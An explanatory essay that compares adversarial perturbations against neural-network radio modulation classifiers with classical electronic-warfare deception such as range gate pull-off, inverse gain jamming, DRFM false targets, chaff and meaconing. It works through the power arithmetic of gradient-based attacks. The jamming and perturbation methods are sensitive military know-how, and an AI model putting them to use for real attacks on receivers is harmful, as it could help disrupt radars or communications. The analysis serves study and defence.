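# Adversarial machine learning attacks on radios and classical electronic warfare: what is new and what is not

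## Signal classifiers, electronic warfare and the question between them

Electronic warfare is the military contest over the radio spectrum. Armed forces listen for an enemy's radios and radars, disrupt or mislead them, and try to keep their own working while the enemy does the same. Adversarial machine learning is a much younger field that studies inputs computed to make a trained model err. Both fields are concerned with modulation classifiers, programs that identify how a received signal encodes its data without the sender's cooperation. Many of these classifiers are now neural networks, and since about 2018 researchers have published ways to make them misidentify signals by adding a small computed signal to the one they receive. Militaries have misled each other's receivers since the Second World War, so it is fair to ask how much of this is new.

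Armed forces have a practical stake in the answer, because they are under pressure to adopt learned tools. Researchers at RUSI, in *Airborne Electronic Warfare in NATO*, argue that Britain's signals analysts and mission-data programmers, who prepare the threat information that aircraft carry, will need to take up machine-learning tools quickly as enemy systems change faster. (RUSI is a British defence research institute.)

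### One transmission through a receiver

Suppose a field radio sends a short burst of data to its headquarters, and an enemy listening post picks it up. The radio uses binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), which sends each bit as one of two opposite phases of the carrier wave. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) describes the difficulty for such a listener, which does not share the two radios' timing and knows very little about their transmission in advance.

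The listening post first detects energy by scanning a band of frequencies for power above the background noise. It then isolates the burst by filtering out neighbouring frequencies and cutting away the time before and after. The isolation is imperfect, and small errors in the estimated centre frequency or start time carry over to every later stage.

The classifier receives a list of IQ samples. At each sampling instant, a digital receiver records two numbers: the in-phase part (I), which is in step with the receiver's own reference wave, and the quadrature part (Q), which is a quarter of a cycle out of step with it. Together they give the strength and phase of the wave at that instant. A plot of I against Q for a clean BPSK signal, sampled once per symbol, shows two clusters of points on opposite sides of the origin. For 16-QAM, which varies strength as well as phase to carry four bits per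 symbol, the points form a grid of sixteen clusters. An error in the centre frequency makes the whole pattern rotate, and noise blurs it.

The classifier then picks a modulation from a fixed list. In RML2016.10a, a public dataset that Flowers and colleagues used for most of their tests, the list has eleven entries and each input is 128 IQ samples long. At eight samples per symbol, that is only sixteen symbols. A classifier that simply reports the most probable entry will also assign a label from the list to a signal whose modulation is not on it.

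The listener usually wants the label for some later step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, treat it as the groundwork for demodulation and decoding, and for later action such as interference. A demodulator set for 16-QAM will produce meaningless output from our BPSK burst. Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *The RFML Ecosystem*, a survey of machine learning on radio signals, list jamming, eavesdropping, locating transmitters and demodulating enemy traffic among the military uses of this kind of sensing. A wrong label can therefore spoil the eavesdropping or lead the listener to ignore a transmitter it would otherwise have tracked.

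### Designed features and learned ones

Engineers have built modulation classifiers in three ways, and the choice affects how an enemy can fool them. One is the likelihood test, in which the designer works out from the physics how probable the received samples would be under each modulation on a list, and the program picks the modulation that makes them most probable. Huang and colleagues call this method theoretically optimal but say that the mathematics is often intractable, the computation heavy and the result fragile when conditions change. These problems arise because the probabilities also depend on things the listener does not know, such as fading along the path and offsets in timing, phase and frequency.

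Feature-based classifiers avoid most of that. An expert chooses quantities that differ between modulations, such as higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that summarise the shape of the cloud of samples. A general-purpose statistical classifier then learns the boundaries between modulations. These programs need little computation to run, but they depend on the expert's choices, and Huang and colleagues report poor accuracy when the signal is weak.

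A neural network can learn its own features from raw IQ samples, given many labelled examples. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that modulation classification was among the most mature uses of machine learning on radio signals and was already used in real products. The 2026 survey reports that networks have greatly improved accuracy, but it still lists robustness, the need for labelled data and model size among the open problems.

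An enemy who knows radio can often guess what a feature-based classifier measures, since its designer drew on the same engineering knowledge. A neural network learns which patterns to rely on, and Wong and colleagues describe such learned behaviour as difficult to reverse engineer. But an attacker who has a copy of the network, or a decent imitation, can calculate which small changes to the input would change its output most. Wong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which perturbations computed on a neural network misled older kinds of statistical classifier, namely support vector machines and decision trees.

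### Decibels, and how small is small

Most claims about these attacks concern power, and engineers compare powers in decibels (dB). The ratio of two powers P₁ and P₂ in decibels is 10 × log₁₀(P₁/P₂), so equal powers give 0 dB, a ratio of ten gives 10 dB, a hundred gives 20 dB and a tenth gives −10 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the ratio of signal power to noise power at the receiver. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the ratio of the power of the attacker's added signal to the power of the signal it is meant to disguise, also at the receiver. A more distant attacker therefore needs more transmitter power for the same PSR.

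Whether a perturbation could pass for noise depends on the SNR as well as the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). If the BPSK burst reaches the listening post with 10 units of power over 1 unit of noise, the SNR is 10 dB. A perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB has a tenth of the signal's power, which is 1 unit, equal to the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, state the general rule that the perturbation-to-noise ratio in decibels is the PSR plus the SNR, here −10 + 10 = 0. They count a perturbation as more or less imperceptible when this ratio is at or below 0 dB. At an SNR of 20 dB, the same PSR would leave the perturbation at ten times the noise power.

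Flowers and colleagues report the inverse of the PSR, signal energy over perturbation energy (E<sub>s</sub>/E<sub>j</sub>), so their 10 dB is a PSR of −10 dB. SNRs are also not always comparable between papers. Wong and colleagues show two signals with an SNR of 0 dB, one sampled many more times per symbol than the other. A filter can combine the extra samples to recover a much cleaner signal, so the two are not equally hard to classify.

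### The three parts of electronic warfare

*Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2020) divides electronic warfare into attack, protection and support. It calls the field "electromagnetic warfare" and replaced an earlier publication titled *Electronic Warfare*, but the older name remains common.

Support means searching for, intercepting, identifying and locating sources of radiation so that a commander can act on them soon. The listening post does support work, although its recordings may later serve longer-term signals intelligence. Attack means using electromagnetic energy to degrade, neutralise or destroy the enemy's ability to fight. It includes jamming and intrusion. The Joint Chiefs' definition of jamming covers any deliberate radiation or reflection that reduces an enemy's effective use of the spectrum. Intrusion is feeding energy into the enemy's transmission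 paths to deceive or confuse. Protection keeps one's own forces working despite enemy interception and attack. Examples are radios that hop between frequencies, better signal processing in the receiver, and wartime reserve modes, which are operating characteristics that a force keeps secret until it needs them.

A signal that makes an enemy's classifier err is an electronic attack on the enemy's electronic support. It is harder to classify when the sender adds it to its own transmission, because the purpose is then to escape notice, which the Joint Chiefs generally count as electronic protection. This difficulty is not new, as the Joint Chiefs already warn that people often mistake defensive electronic attack for protection.

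### The perturbation and where it enters

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal, computed from a trained model or a stand-in for it, that makes the model misclassify its input. Each input is a point in a space with 256 dimensions, one for each of the 128 I and 128 Q values. The classifier divides this space into regions, with one or more for each modulation, and the perturbation moves a received signal across a nearby boundary. Sadeghi and Larsson stress that the perturbation is a carefully chosen direction in this space, unlike random noise. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), a more recent paper on defending modulation classifiers, still defines it in essentially the same way. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. The signal can still carry its message, so headquarters may decode the BPSK burst while the enemy labels it as something else.

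Most early work on perturbations concerned images, which the attacker edits directly. A radio attacker usually has to transmit something over the air. Flowers and colleagues sort attacks by where the perturbation enters.

With direct access, the attacker adds the perturbation at the classifier's input, inside the enemy's processing chain. The path through the air and the receiver's imperfections can't distort it, and it never reaches the friendly receiver. Flowers and colleagues consider this a good measure of the worst case but a less realistic threat, because the attacker must already have broken into the enemy's equipment.

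In "self protect", the sender adds the perturbation to its own signal before transmitting, so the two are perfectly synchronized. But noise and frequency errors then affect the perturbation too, and the intended receiver gets it along with the message. The sender therefore has to watch the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that this receiver decodes wrongly, just as image attacks have to account for the human eye. Power used for the perturbation is also unavailable for the message. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) is an example of research that seeks covert perturbations for secure communication.

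The last arrangement is "cover", in which a separate transmitter sends the perturbation and the two signals combine only at the eavesdropper. One well-powered unit could cover several small radios that have no spare battery power, and a directional antenna could keep most of the disturbance away from the friendly receiver. However, the cover transmitter cannot align its signal with the message sample by sample, so the perturbation has to work whatever its time shift.

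### What the two sides claim

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) found their attacks "significantly more powerful than classical jamming attacks" and concluded that they had exposed "a fundamental vulnerability" of deep learning in this role. They suspected that other learned parts of a radio would share it. Their comparison with jamming is limited in two ways. They simulated the attacks without modelling the path the perturbation would travel, which is why Flowers and colleagues class the work as direct access. Their "classical jamming" was also just random noise at the same power as the perturbation. Noise jamming is the crudest electronic-warfare technique, so beating it is little evidence of how a perturbation compares with a signal designed to deceive.

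Flowers and colleagues see less difference between the fields. In a footnote, they say they use "jamming signal" and "perturbation signal" interchangeably because a perturbation is an electronic signal deliberately crafted to impair the eavesdropper. They are clearly right by the Joint Chiefs' definition, but that definition is too broad to settle much about how the signals work.

A more practical doubt is whether such attacks are feasible in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues judged that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI demand too much of the attacker, who often has simpler methods. Their study left out decoys and other attempts to create false detections, and its signals intelligence test used recorded voices, so it applies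 to modulation classifiers only by analogy. Wong and colleagues (2020) made the related objection that the wireless channel forces the attacker to use so much power that the perturbation spoils the attacker's own communication. They expected better attacks to get round this. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND study in warning that academic attacks may fail in real-world situations.

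These positions can all be true. A classifier may be very easy to fool at its input and still be an unattractive target for an enemy who can drown out or hide the signal by means that also work on human operators. Whether perturbations are "new" depends on the part of the attack, so it helps to compare the two traditions on six points.

### Six points of comparison

Noise jamming leaves a receiver with nothing usable, while deceptive jamming leads it to a false conclusion. An adversarial perturbation is a form of deception, and the comparison should test whether it produces any error that false echoes, copied signals and disguised transmissions could not.

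The boldest claims of novelty concern power. A fair test compares the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) at which each method causes the same error, and includes deceptive signals as well as noise.

Delivery covers everything that affects the signal between the attacker's transmitter and the receiver's decision, including distance, noise, timing and filters. A perturbation that works when the attacker has direct access to the classifier's input may fail when transmitted over the air. Electronic-warfare engineers have had to get shaped signals into opponents' receivers for decades.

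Classical jamming requires knowing the victim's frequencies and signal patterns in advance, and designing a perturbation may also require knowing the victim's model. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model and a black-box attack assumes none of its design or parameters, but "black-box" is used loosely. Flowers and colleagues point out that the black-box attacker in the 2018 study still had the whole training dataset, which an army is unlikely to publish.

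Every receiver can be attacked through its antenna. Military receivers commonly have a second point of attack, a library of known signals that can be wrong or out of date. A learned classifier adds its training data and the software used to train and run it. The 2025 survey of AI supply chains reports that, for an attacker who already has access to the computers, attacking the software around a model is often more practical than computing a perturbation.

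Recovery is how the victim notices and repairs the damage. In electronic warfare this means reprogramming, or changing the software, settings or signal library of fielded equipment after the enemy's signals or methods change. The owner of a learned classifier can retrain it on examples of the attack, but only once somebody has noticed the attack, which is difficult because a mislabelled burst looks much like any other entry in the listening post's log.

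## How electronic warfare deceives conventional receivers

A pulse radar sends a short burst of radio energy and measures how long the echo takes to return. Radio waves cover about 300 m in a microsecond, and the pulse travels out and back, so each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 m of distance. The echo from an aircraft 30 km away arrives after 200 microseconds.

When a radar tracks one aircraft, for instance to aim guns, echoes from everything else get in the way. The receiver therefore examines only a short slice of time around the expected echo, typically a few microseconds, called the range gate. On the earliest sets, an operator kept the gate over the target by hand. By the end of the Second World War, engineers were testing circuits that moved it automatically. These circuits saved labour, but they followed a fixed rule that an enemy could exploit.

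### Stealing the range gate

In one common design, the circuit splits the gate into an early half and a late half and measures the energy in each, E and L. After each pulse it computes

error = (L − E) / (L + E)

and moves the gate later if the error is positive and earlier if it is negative. With a single echo in the gate, the circuit settles with the echo in the middle and then follows it as the aircraft moves. Nothing in the rule tests where the energy came from.

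Range gate pull-off takes advantage of this. Suppose an aircraft is flying straight at the radar at 250 m per second and the radar locks on to its echo at 30 km. A jammer on the aircraft receives each radar pulse and sends a copy back almost at once, so the copy and the echo overlap in the gate. The jammer makes the copy, say, ten times as strong as the echo, which is a PSR of +10 dB if we treat the copy as the perturbation. This is not hard, because the aircraft scatters the radar's energy in all directions and little of it returns, whereas the jammer's signal makes only the return trip. Most receivers also reduce their sensitivity to suit the strongest signal in the gate, which makes the true echo fainter still.

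The jammer then delays its copies by about 1.67 microseconds more each second. If the radar sends a thousand pulses a second, each copy lags the echo by less than two nanoseconds more than the one before, which moves the false target by only 25 cm. The late half of the gate receives slightly more energy than the early half, and the gate shifts to restore the balance. While the two signals still overlap, the balance point lies about ten elevenths of the way from the echo to the copy, because the copy has ten times the echo's power.

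After six seconds the added delay has reached 10 microseconds, or 1,500 m. The aircraft is now at 28.5 km, but the gate is still at 30 km, following a false target that appears stationary. The true echo arrives before the gate opens, so the receiver discards it. Then the jammer stops transmitting. The gate contains only noise, so the radar loses its lock and has to search for the aircraft again. If it finds the aircraft, the jammer can repeat the process.

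A jammer needs time to respond, so its copy begins slightly after the true echo. Radar designers exploited this delay with leading-edge trackers, which stay on the aircraft by following the front edge of the earliest return. Jammer designers responded by covering that edge with a burst of noise while the copy pulled the gate away. To time the noise, the jammer measures the interval between earlier pulses and predicts when the next will arrive. If the prediction is accurate enough, the jammer can also place copies ahead of the echo and pull the gate in either direction, which defeats leading-edge tracking. The radar can disrupt the prediction by varying the interval or frequency from pulse to pulse. The jammer then has to wait for each pulse, and its false targets can only appear farther away than the aircraft.

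### Velocity and angle

Some radars select their target by speed. An approaching aircraft raises the frequency of the echo by an amount proportional to its speed, called the Doppler shift. For a radar working at 10 GHz, each metre per second adds about 67 Hz, so the aircraft in the example shifts the echo by nearly 17 kHz. The receiver passes the signal through a bank of narrow filters, one for each band of speeds, and tracks the signal in the filter that contains the target's echo. In velocity gate pull-off, the jammer first repeats the frequency it receives, so that its copy strengthens the signal in that filter. It then changes the frequency slowly until the tracker follows the copy into a neighbouring filter and loses the aircraft. The jammer can shift the frequency up or down, so it has no lag to overcome.

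Pulse-Doppler radars measure both delay and frequency. If the jammer in the example changed only the delay, its false target would appear stationary by one measurement and closing at 250 m per second by the other, and a radar that compared the two could reject it. To make a convincing copy, the jammer has to change both consistently.

Angle deception worked against radars with conical scanning. The beam of such a radar points slightly off the antenna's axis and spins, tracing out a cone. If the target is on the axis, the echo is steady. If the target is off the axis, the echo rises and falls once per turn, and the timing of the peak shows which side the target is on. The radar steers the antenna towards the peak until the variation disappears. Germany's Würzburg radars, which directed anti-aircraft guns, scanned 25 times a second.

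A jammer on the aircraft can detect the same rise and fall in the pulses that reach it. In a technique called inverse gain, it sends back copies of the pulses that are strongest when the incoming pulses are weakest. If the copies are powerful enough, the combined signal peaks on the wrong side and the radar steers its antenna away from the aircraft. The Allies used jammers of this type against Würzburg radars near the end of the war.

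To counter this, some radars transmitted a steady beam and scanned only with the receiving antenna, which hid the scan rate from the aircraft. Jammers then swept through a range of likely rates and disturbed the radar whenever the jamming rate matched the scan rate. This worked less well than inverse gain jamming but still gave some protection.

Monopulse radar removed this weakness by receiving each echo in several overlapping beams at once and comparing their strengths. If the left beam receives 1.2 units and the right beam 0.8, the difference divided by the sum is 0.2, and the radar uses this ratio to determine how far to turn. If a jammer on the aircraft makes the signal ten times stronger, the beams receive 12 and 8 units and the ratio is still 0.2. Varying the strength from pulse to pulse therefore does not affect the measured angle, and a strong jamming signal only makes the aircraft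 easier to track. This is one of the main reasons monopulse radars became popular after the war.

### Copies held in digital memory

All of these techniques need a good copy of the radar's signal. Early jammers stored a pulse by sending it repeatedly through a delay line and an amplifier, and the copy deteriorated with every pass. That limited how long the jammer could hold it and therefore how far it could move a false target. Engineers had described a digital replacement, digital radio frequency memory (DRFM), by 1975. It samples the incoming signal, stores the samples and rebuilds the signal whenever the jammer needs it. The stored samples do not degrade, so the copy can be as good after a millisecond as after a microsecond. Many designs store IQ samples, the same pairs of numbers that a modulation classifier takes as input.

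The copy is also coherent, meaning that the peaks and troughs of its wave keep a fixed relation to those of the wave the radar sent. Modern radars rely on coherence in two ways. They often send a long pulse that contains a pattern, such as a steady sweep in frequency, and compare each return with that pattern, and a match produces a sharp peak. They also add up the returns from many pulses, which reinforce one another only if their waves line up. A coherent copy matches the pattern and adds up across pulses as a real echo does, while random noise matches no pattern and mostly cancels itself out, so the copy affects the radar much more than noise of the same power.

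Noise also alerts the operator to the jamming. An operator whose screen fills with noise can often work out the direction it comes from, whereas a coherent copy of the radar's pulse appears on the screen as an aircraft.

Once the signal is in memory, the jammer can alter each property that the radar measures. It changes the delay to set the apparent distance and the frequency to set the apparent speed. A stronger copy looks like a larger aircraft, and several copies of one pulse look like a formation. To create a target nearer than the real aircraft, the jammer sends a copy before the next pulse arrives. If the pulses come 1,000 microseconds apart, it sends the stored copy 990 microseconds after the last one, and the false target appears 1.5 km in front of the aircraft. This fails if the radar changes its pulses unpredictably. A jammer with antennas spaced apart on the aircraft can even mislead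 a monopulse radar, because two slightly different copies combine into a wave that reaches the radar tilted, as if it came from another direction.

### Chaff

Chaff produces false echoes much more cheaply and without a transmitter. It consists of thin metal strips dropped from an aircraft, which reflect strongly when they are about half the radar's wavelength long. Würzburg radars worked near 560 MHz, a wavelength of about 54 cm, so strips about 27 cm long suited them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe chaff as strips of various lengths, which can affect radars on different frequencies, and classify it as passive electronic attack.

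Britain first used chaff, which it called "Window", on a large scale in the raids on Hamburg in July 1943. Both sides had the idea earlier. RAF Fighter Command objected to using it because Germany could easily copy it for raids on Britain, and Germany held back for fear that Britain would copy it.

Early radars treated any reflection as a target if it stood out from the noise at some distance and bearing. A cloud of metal strips, or chaff, met that standard as well as a bomber did. An attacker therefore needed to know little more than the radar's wavelength and did not have to follow its pulses or scan.

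British engineers tested chaff against the automatic tracking of a late-war night-fighter radar, the AI Mark IX. They expected the radar to ignore the chaff, because the strips slow down quickly after release and should have dropped out of the range gate while the aircraft flew on. Instead, the radar locked on to the strips every time, and the aircraft disappeared from the display. The tracking circuit had no built-in knowledge of how aircraft fly, so it could not reject a target that seemed to stop in mid-air. Range gate pull-off deliberately produces the same effect electronically.

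### What doctrine calls deception

American doctrine long grouped these methods under one term, electromagnetic deception. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012) describes it as deliberately radiating, re-radiating, altering, suppressing, absorbing, denying, enhancing or reflecting electromagnetic energy in order to convey misleading information "to an enemy or to enemy EM-dependent weapons" and so weaken the enemy's fighting power. The wording is older than that manual, since almost the same text appears in Boing Boing's *GI Jargon* (2003), a blog post that copied entries from the US defence department's dictionary.

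The 2012 manual divides deception into three kinds. Imitative deception copies the enemy's own emissions, for example by joining an enemy radio network and posing as one of its stations. Simulative deception simulates friendly capabilities, whether they exist or not. A few trucks could transmit the radio traffic of a headquarters that is somewhere else. Manipulative deception removes or falsifies "telltale indicators" in a force's own emissions. For example, a unit might keep its radio traffic at a normal level before an attack so that a surge does not reveal its date.

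These kinds overlap. A false echo from a DRFM jammer is imitative because it reuses the enemy's own waveform, and simulative because it represents a friendly aircraft that is not there. The categories were probably easiest to apply to voice and Morse traffic, where a sender pretends to be somebody in particular.

In the same manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff removed the three terms from the joint dictionary, along with "meaconing" and "jamming", but kept the entry for "electromagnetic jamming". The body of the manual still describes meaconing and the three kinds of deception among the principal activities of electronic warfare, so the removals do not mean that the US armed forces had abandoned these practices.

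The 2020 publication that replaced the manual changed more. Its glossary still defines masking, intrusion, jamming and chaff, but it has no entry for electromagnetic deception, and its appendix on electromagnetic warfare activities does not mention the three kinds of deception. The Joint Chiefs of Staff now treat deception mainly as one of four effects an electronic attack can have, along with destroying, degrading and disrupting. They say an attack deceives when it presents enemy operators and "higher-level processing functions" with erroneous inputs. Their examples of offensive attack include using deception techniques to confuse intelligence and surveillance systems. They also warn against confusing deception by electronic attack with military deception, which usually aims false messages at higher-level decision makers and requires different legal authority.

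The newer doctrine defines deception by its effect on the victim, whereas the older categories were based on what the sender was pretending to be. The phrase about processing functions was already in the 2012 manual, so American doctrine covered deception of automatic processing stages, as well as of people, at least six years before Sadeghi and Larsson published their attacks on modulation classifiers.

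The practices that the dropped terms described remain a concern. The U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023), which builds on the 2020 publication, lists deceptive entry into radio networks among the things enemy forces will try. This is imitative deception under another name. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) also treats the spectrum as a place where forces can still deceive an enemy.

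### Masking and meaconing

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define masking as controlled radiation on friendly frequencies that shields friendly communications and electronic systems from enemy electronic support and signals intelligence "without significantly degrading the operation of friendly systems". For example, a unit could send a steady filler signal on its own network's frequencies so that a listener could not easily tell when real messages were passing. Avoiding interference with friendly systems is difficult because friendly and enemy receivers are listening on the same frequencies. A force can meet this condition through geography, directional antennas, or a masking signal that friendly receivers know in advance and can subtract.

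Meaconing misleads navigators by rebroadcasting a radio beacon's signal on the same frequency. In the Second World War, British stations did this to the beacons that guided German bombers. A navigator who took a bearing on the beacon received two identical signals from different places, and the bearing pointed towards the stronger one or somewhere between them.

The same method works on satellite navigation, where a receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If an attacker picks up these signals with one antenna and rebroadcasts them with enough power, a receiver that accepts them will calculate the position of that antenna instead of its own. It will treat the extra delay, which is the same for every satellite, as an error in its own clock. Encrypting the signals does not by itself prevent this, because the attacker does not need to read or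 change them.

### Attacks on the receiver's rule

Classical jamming's reputation as a contest of power fits noise jamming, in which the attacker drowns out the signal and the receiver's algorithm hardly matters. For deceptive techniques, it helps to ask whether a better-designed receiver could have reached the right answer from the same signals.

If a DRFM copy used as a false target agrees with a real echo in delay, frequency, strength and direction, the radar receives the same signal that an aircraft in that position would have returned. No algorithm can tell the two apart without other evidence. Reporting an aircraft is therefore a reasonable response to the forged signal. A well-made meacon is a similar case.

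Inverse gain jamming and the simple form of range gate pull-off attack the receiver's algorithm, even though that algorithm was implemented in valves and motors. The received signals still contain the right answer, but the receiver's method of extracting it gives the wrong one. Under inverse gain jamming, the echo still comes from the true direction, and a monopulse radar facing the same jammer would point straight at the aircraft. A conical-scan radar errs because it infers direction from changes in signal strength over time, and the jammer supplies false changes. In simple range gate pull-off, the true echo keeps arriving ahead of the copy, so a leading-edge tracker would follow the true echo.

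An adversarial perturbation resembles this second group much more than it resembles a forged echo. A perturbed BPSK burst still has its two phases, and a different classifier might label it correctly. The idea of exploiting the receiver's procedure while leaving the evidence largely intact therefore goes back at least to the jammers that turned Würzburg antennas away from their targets.

Inverse gain jamming and adversarial perturbations both exploit a receiver's algorithm, but they differ in how the attacker finds the weakness. A conical-scan tracker acts on one varying quantity, the strength of the echo, and an engineer can explain in a sentence why reversing the variation turns the antenna the wrong way. The classifier in the RML2016.10a example acts on 256 numbers, and a perturbation changes most of them slightly in a pattern that has no such explanation. Radar engineers could design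 inverse gain jamming from general principles and a few measurements, whereas the attacker of a network needs the network itself, or an imitation of it, to compute the perturbation.

The classical attacks on the algorithm also rely on strong signals. Pull-off needs a copy stronger than the echo, and inverse gain needs enough power to reverse the peak. An adversarial perturbation, at its most effective, works with less power than the signal it accompanies, and the older techniques have no close equivalent to this. Pull-off does depend on small steps, however, because the gate would not follow a copy that jumped 1,500 m at once.

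### Does a perturbation fit the definition?

A perturbation sent over the air can meet all four parts of the 2012 definition of electromagnetic deception, if the definition is read literally. The sender deliberately radiates energy, or alters energy it was going to radiate anyway. It intends to convey misleading information, namely the wrong modulation. The information goes to an enemy, in this case the listening post. If the post then uses the wrong demodulator or ignores the transmitter, the enemy's ability to fight is slightly reduced.

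The second part is the most open to dispute. A false echo indicates an aircraft to any radar of the right type and to the person watching its screen. One classifier, and perhaps others trained in a similar way, would label a perturbed BPSK burst 16-QAM, though an analyst who plotted the samples might see BPSK with some noise. It is a little odd to say that a signal conveys information that only one program would find in it. But the definition includes misleading information sent to "enemy EM-dependent weapons", which process signals in their own peculiar ways. Inverse gain jamming, for example, conveys a false direction only to radars that scan in a particular way. The 2020 wording, which includes erroneous inputs to processing functions, covers the perturbed burst even more easily.

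The perturbation also fits the old electronic warfare categories. Modulation is a telltale indicator of the kind of radio in use, so a sender that disguises its own modulation is practising manipulative deception. If the sender chooses the perturbation to make the classifier report the enemy's own modulation, the deception could be called imitative. Sending the perturbation from a separate transmitter to protect another radio, which Flowers and colleagues call "cover", matches the definition of masking almost exactly, including the requirement to leave friendly reception largely undisturbed.

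Direct access is outside the definition because an attacker who changes the numbers inside the enemy's computer radiates nothing. A commander would more naturally treat this as a cyber attack. Results that rely on direct access, such as those of Sadeghi and Larsson, are therefore evidence of the classifier's weakness, but they do not show that an electronic deception would succeed.

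## Why a computed perturbation needs less power than noise

Attacks with direct access to the classifier's input are unrealistic against a listening post, but they isolate how much power it takes to exploit the classifier itself.

### Searching for the smallest change

A neural network reports the modulation to which it gives the highest score. Sadeghi and Larsson state the attacker's task as an optimisation. Given a received signal x, find the perturbation r that

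minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

Here r is a list of 256 numbers to add to the 256 numbers in x. Its length, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in r. They chose this measure because the squared length is proportional to the perturbation's power.

The exact answer is hard to compute for a neural network, so attackers approximate it with the method used in training. Training uses a loss L, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. A program computes how L would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce L. An attacker who has the network can instead compute how L would change if each of the 256 input numbers changed slightly. The resulting list of 256 slopes is the gradient, ∇ₓL, which gives the direction in which a small change to the signal raises the loss fastest.

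The fast gradient method takes one step in that direction:

r = α ∇ₓL(x, true label)

The number α sets the power. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label subtracts the gradient of the loss for that label, r = −α ∇ₓL(x, wanted label), which raises the network's score for it. The best-known version comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who worked on images and kept only the sign of each slope:

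r = ε sign(∇ₓL)

Every input number then moves up or down by the same small amount ε. Flowers and colleagues adapted this fast gradient sign method to radio by setting ε to give a chosen perturbation power. If each symbol has an energy of 1, then ε = √(PSR / (2 × samples per symbol)), where PSR is the perturbation-to-signal ratio written as a fraction. For a PSR of −10 dB (0.1) and eight samples per symbol, ε is √(0.1/16), or about 0.079. The in-phase samples of our BPSK burst would have a typical size of about 0.35, so each shifts by less than a quarter of that.

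Sadeghi and Larsson saw that the fast gradient method wastes power in two ways. It uses all the power the attacker allows, even when less would do, and it does not look for the wrong label that takes the least power to reach. For each of the ten wrong labels, their algorithm computes the gradient towards that label and then searches along that line by bisection for the point where the label changes. Suppose the largest permitted perturbation has length 1. The algorithm tries 0.5, and if the label changes, it tries 0.25. If the label is now correct again, it tries 0.375, and it continues this way, halving the uncertainty each time. After ten trials it has located the change of label to within a thousandth. It then keeps the shortest of the perturbations it found.

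The resulting perturbation is small but not necessarily the smallest, because the program checks only ten straight lines through a space of 256 dimensions. Bisection also relies on a signal staying mislabelled once it has crossed a boundary, but Flowers and colleagues examined a 16-QAM signal for which extra power did not always help the attacker. Other attacks recompute the gradient after each of many small steps, which takes more computation and usually finds better perturbations. If anything, all of these methods therefore overestimate the power that an ideal attacker would need.

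### Adding up 256 small changes

A simpler classifier shows why a computed perturbation needs less power than noise. Suppose it multiplies each of the 256 input numbers by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the products, and reports BPSK if the total is positive and something else otherwise. For our burst, the total is +20.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every number with a weight of +1 by ε and raises every number with a weight of −1 by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε, so the 256 changes together lower it by 256ε. An ε just over 0.078 changes the label.

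If the attacker instead moves each number up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total typically changes by √256 × ε, or 16ε. A typical change of 20 then requires an ε of 1.25, which is 16 times what the aligned perturbation needs. Power is proportional to the square of ε, so the random perturbation needs 256 times the power, or 24 dB more.

Even then the random perturbation usually fails. Half the time it moves the score further into the BPSK region, and at ε = 1.25 it changes the label in only about one case in six. Random changes cannot make this classifier mislabel the burst more than half the time, however much power the attacker uses, while the aligned perturbation succeeds every time.

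Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to argue that adversarial examples arise because networks add up their inputs in a largely linear way. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on perturbed ones.

The result also holds approximately for many neural networks, although they are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where d is the number of inputs. The proof covers linear classifiers and nonlinear ones whose boundaries do not curve too sharply. For an attacker who can choose freely within only m randomly selected directions, they found a ratio of √(d/m). With 256 inputs and 16 such directions, the attacker needs a perturbation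 four times as large as the smallest one, which takes 12 dB more power. That is still 12 dB less than random noise needs.

### The same 24 dB in a correlator

Radio engineers have long used this arithmetic. In a spread-spectrum radio, the sender might replace each bit with a fixed pattern of 256 positive and negative values. The receiver multiplies each incoming sample by the corresponding value in the pattern and adds up the products, which is called correlation. A signal of amplitude a that matches the pattern gives a total of 256a, whereas random noise of the same power typically gives 16a. The matched signal is therefore 16 times as large at the output, or 256 times as powerful. This 24 dB advantage is the receiver's processing gain.

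A radar that sends long patterned pulses gets the same kind of gain on the true echo, and also on a copy of the pulse sent back by a jammer with digital radio frequency memory (DRFM).

The simple classifier in the example is a correlator whose pattern is its list of weights. It gives processing gain to a perturbation aligned with those weights but not to noise. Goodfellow and colleagues come close to this point when they describe a linear model as having to respond to the signal that best fits its weights, even if other signals are much stronger. A radar engineer would recognise that as the purpose of a matched filter. The 24 dB saving is therefore not new, at least in the linear case.

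The origin of the pattern is new. An engineer chooses a radar's pulse, and an enemy can record it when the radar broadcasts it. A classifier's weights come from training on thousands of examples, not from an engineer's design, and the classifier never transmits them. They also need not resemble anything an engineer would call a feature of the signal. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the best perturbation against their digit classifier, a person could not readily see its connection to 3s and 7s.

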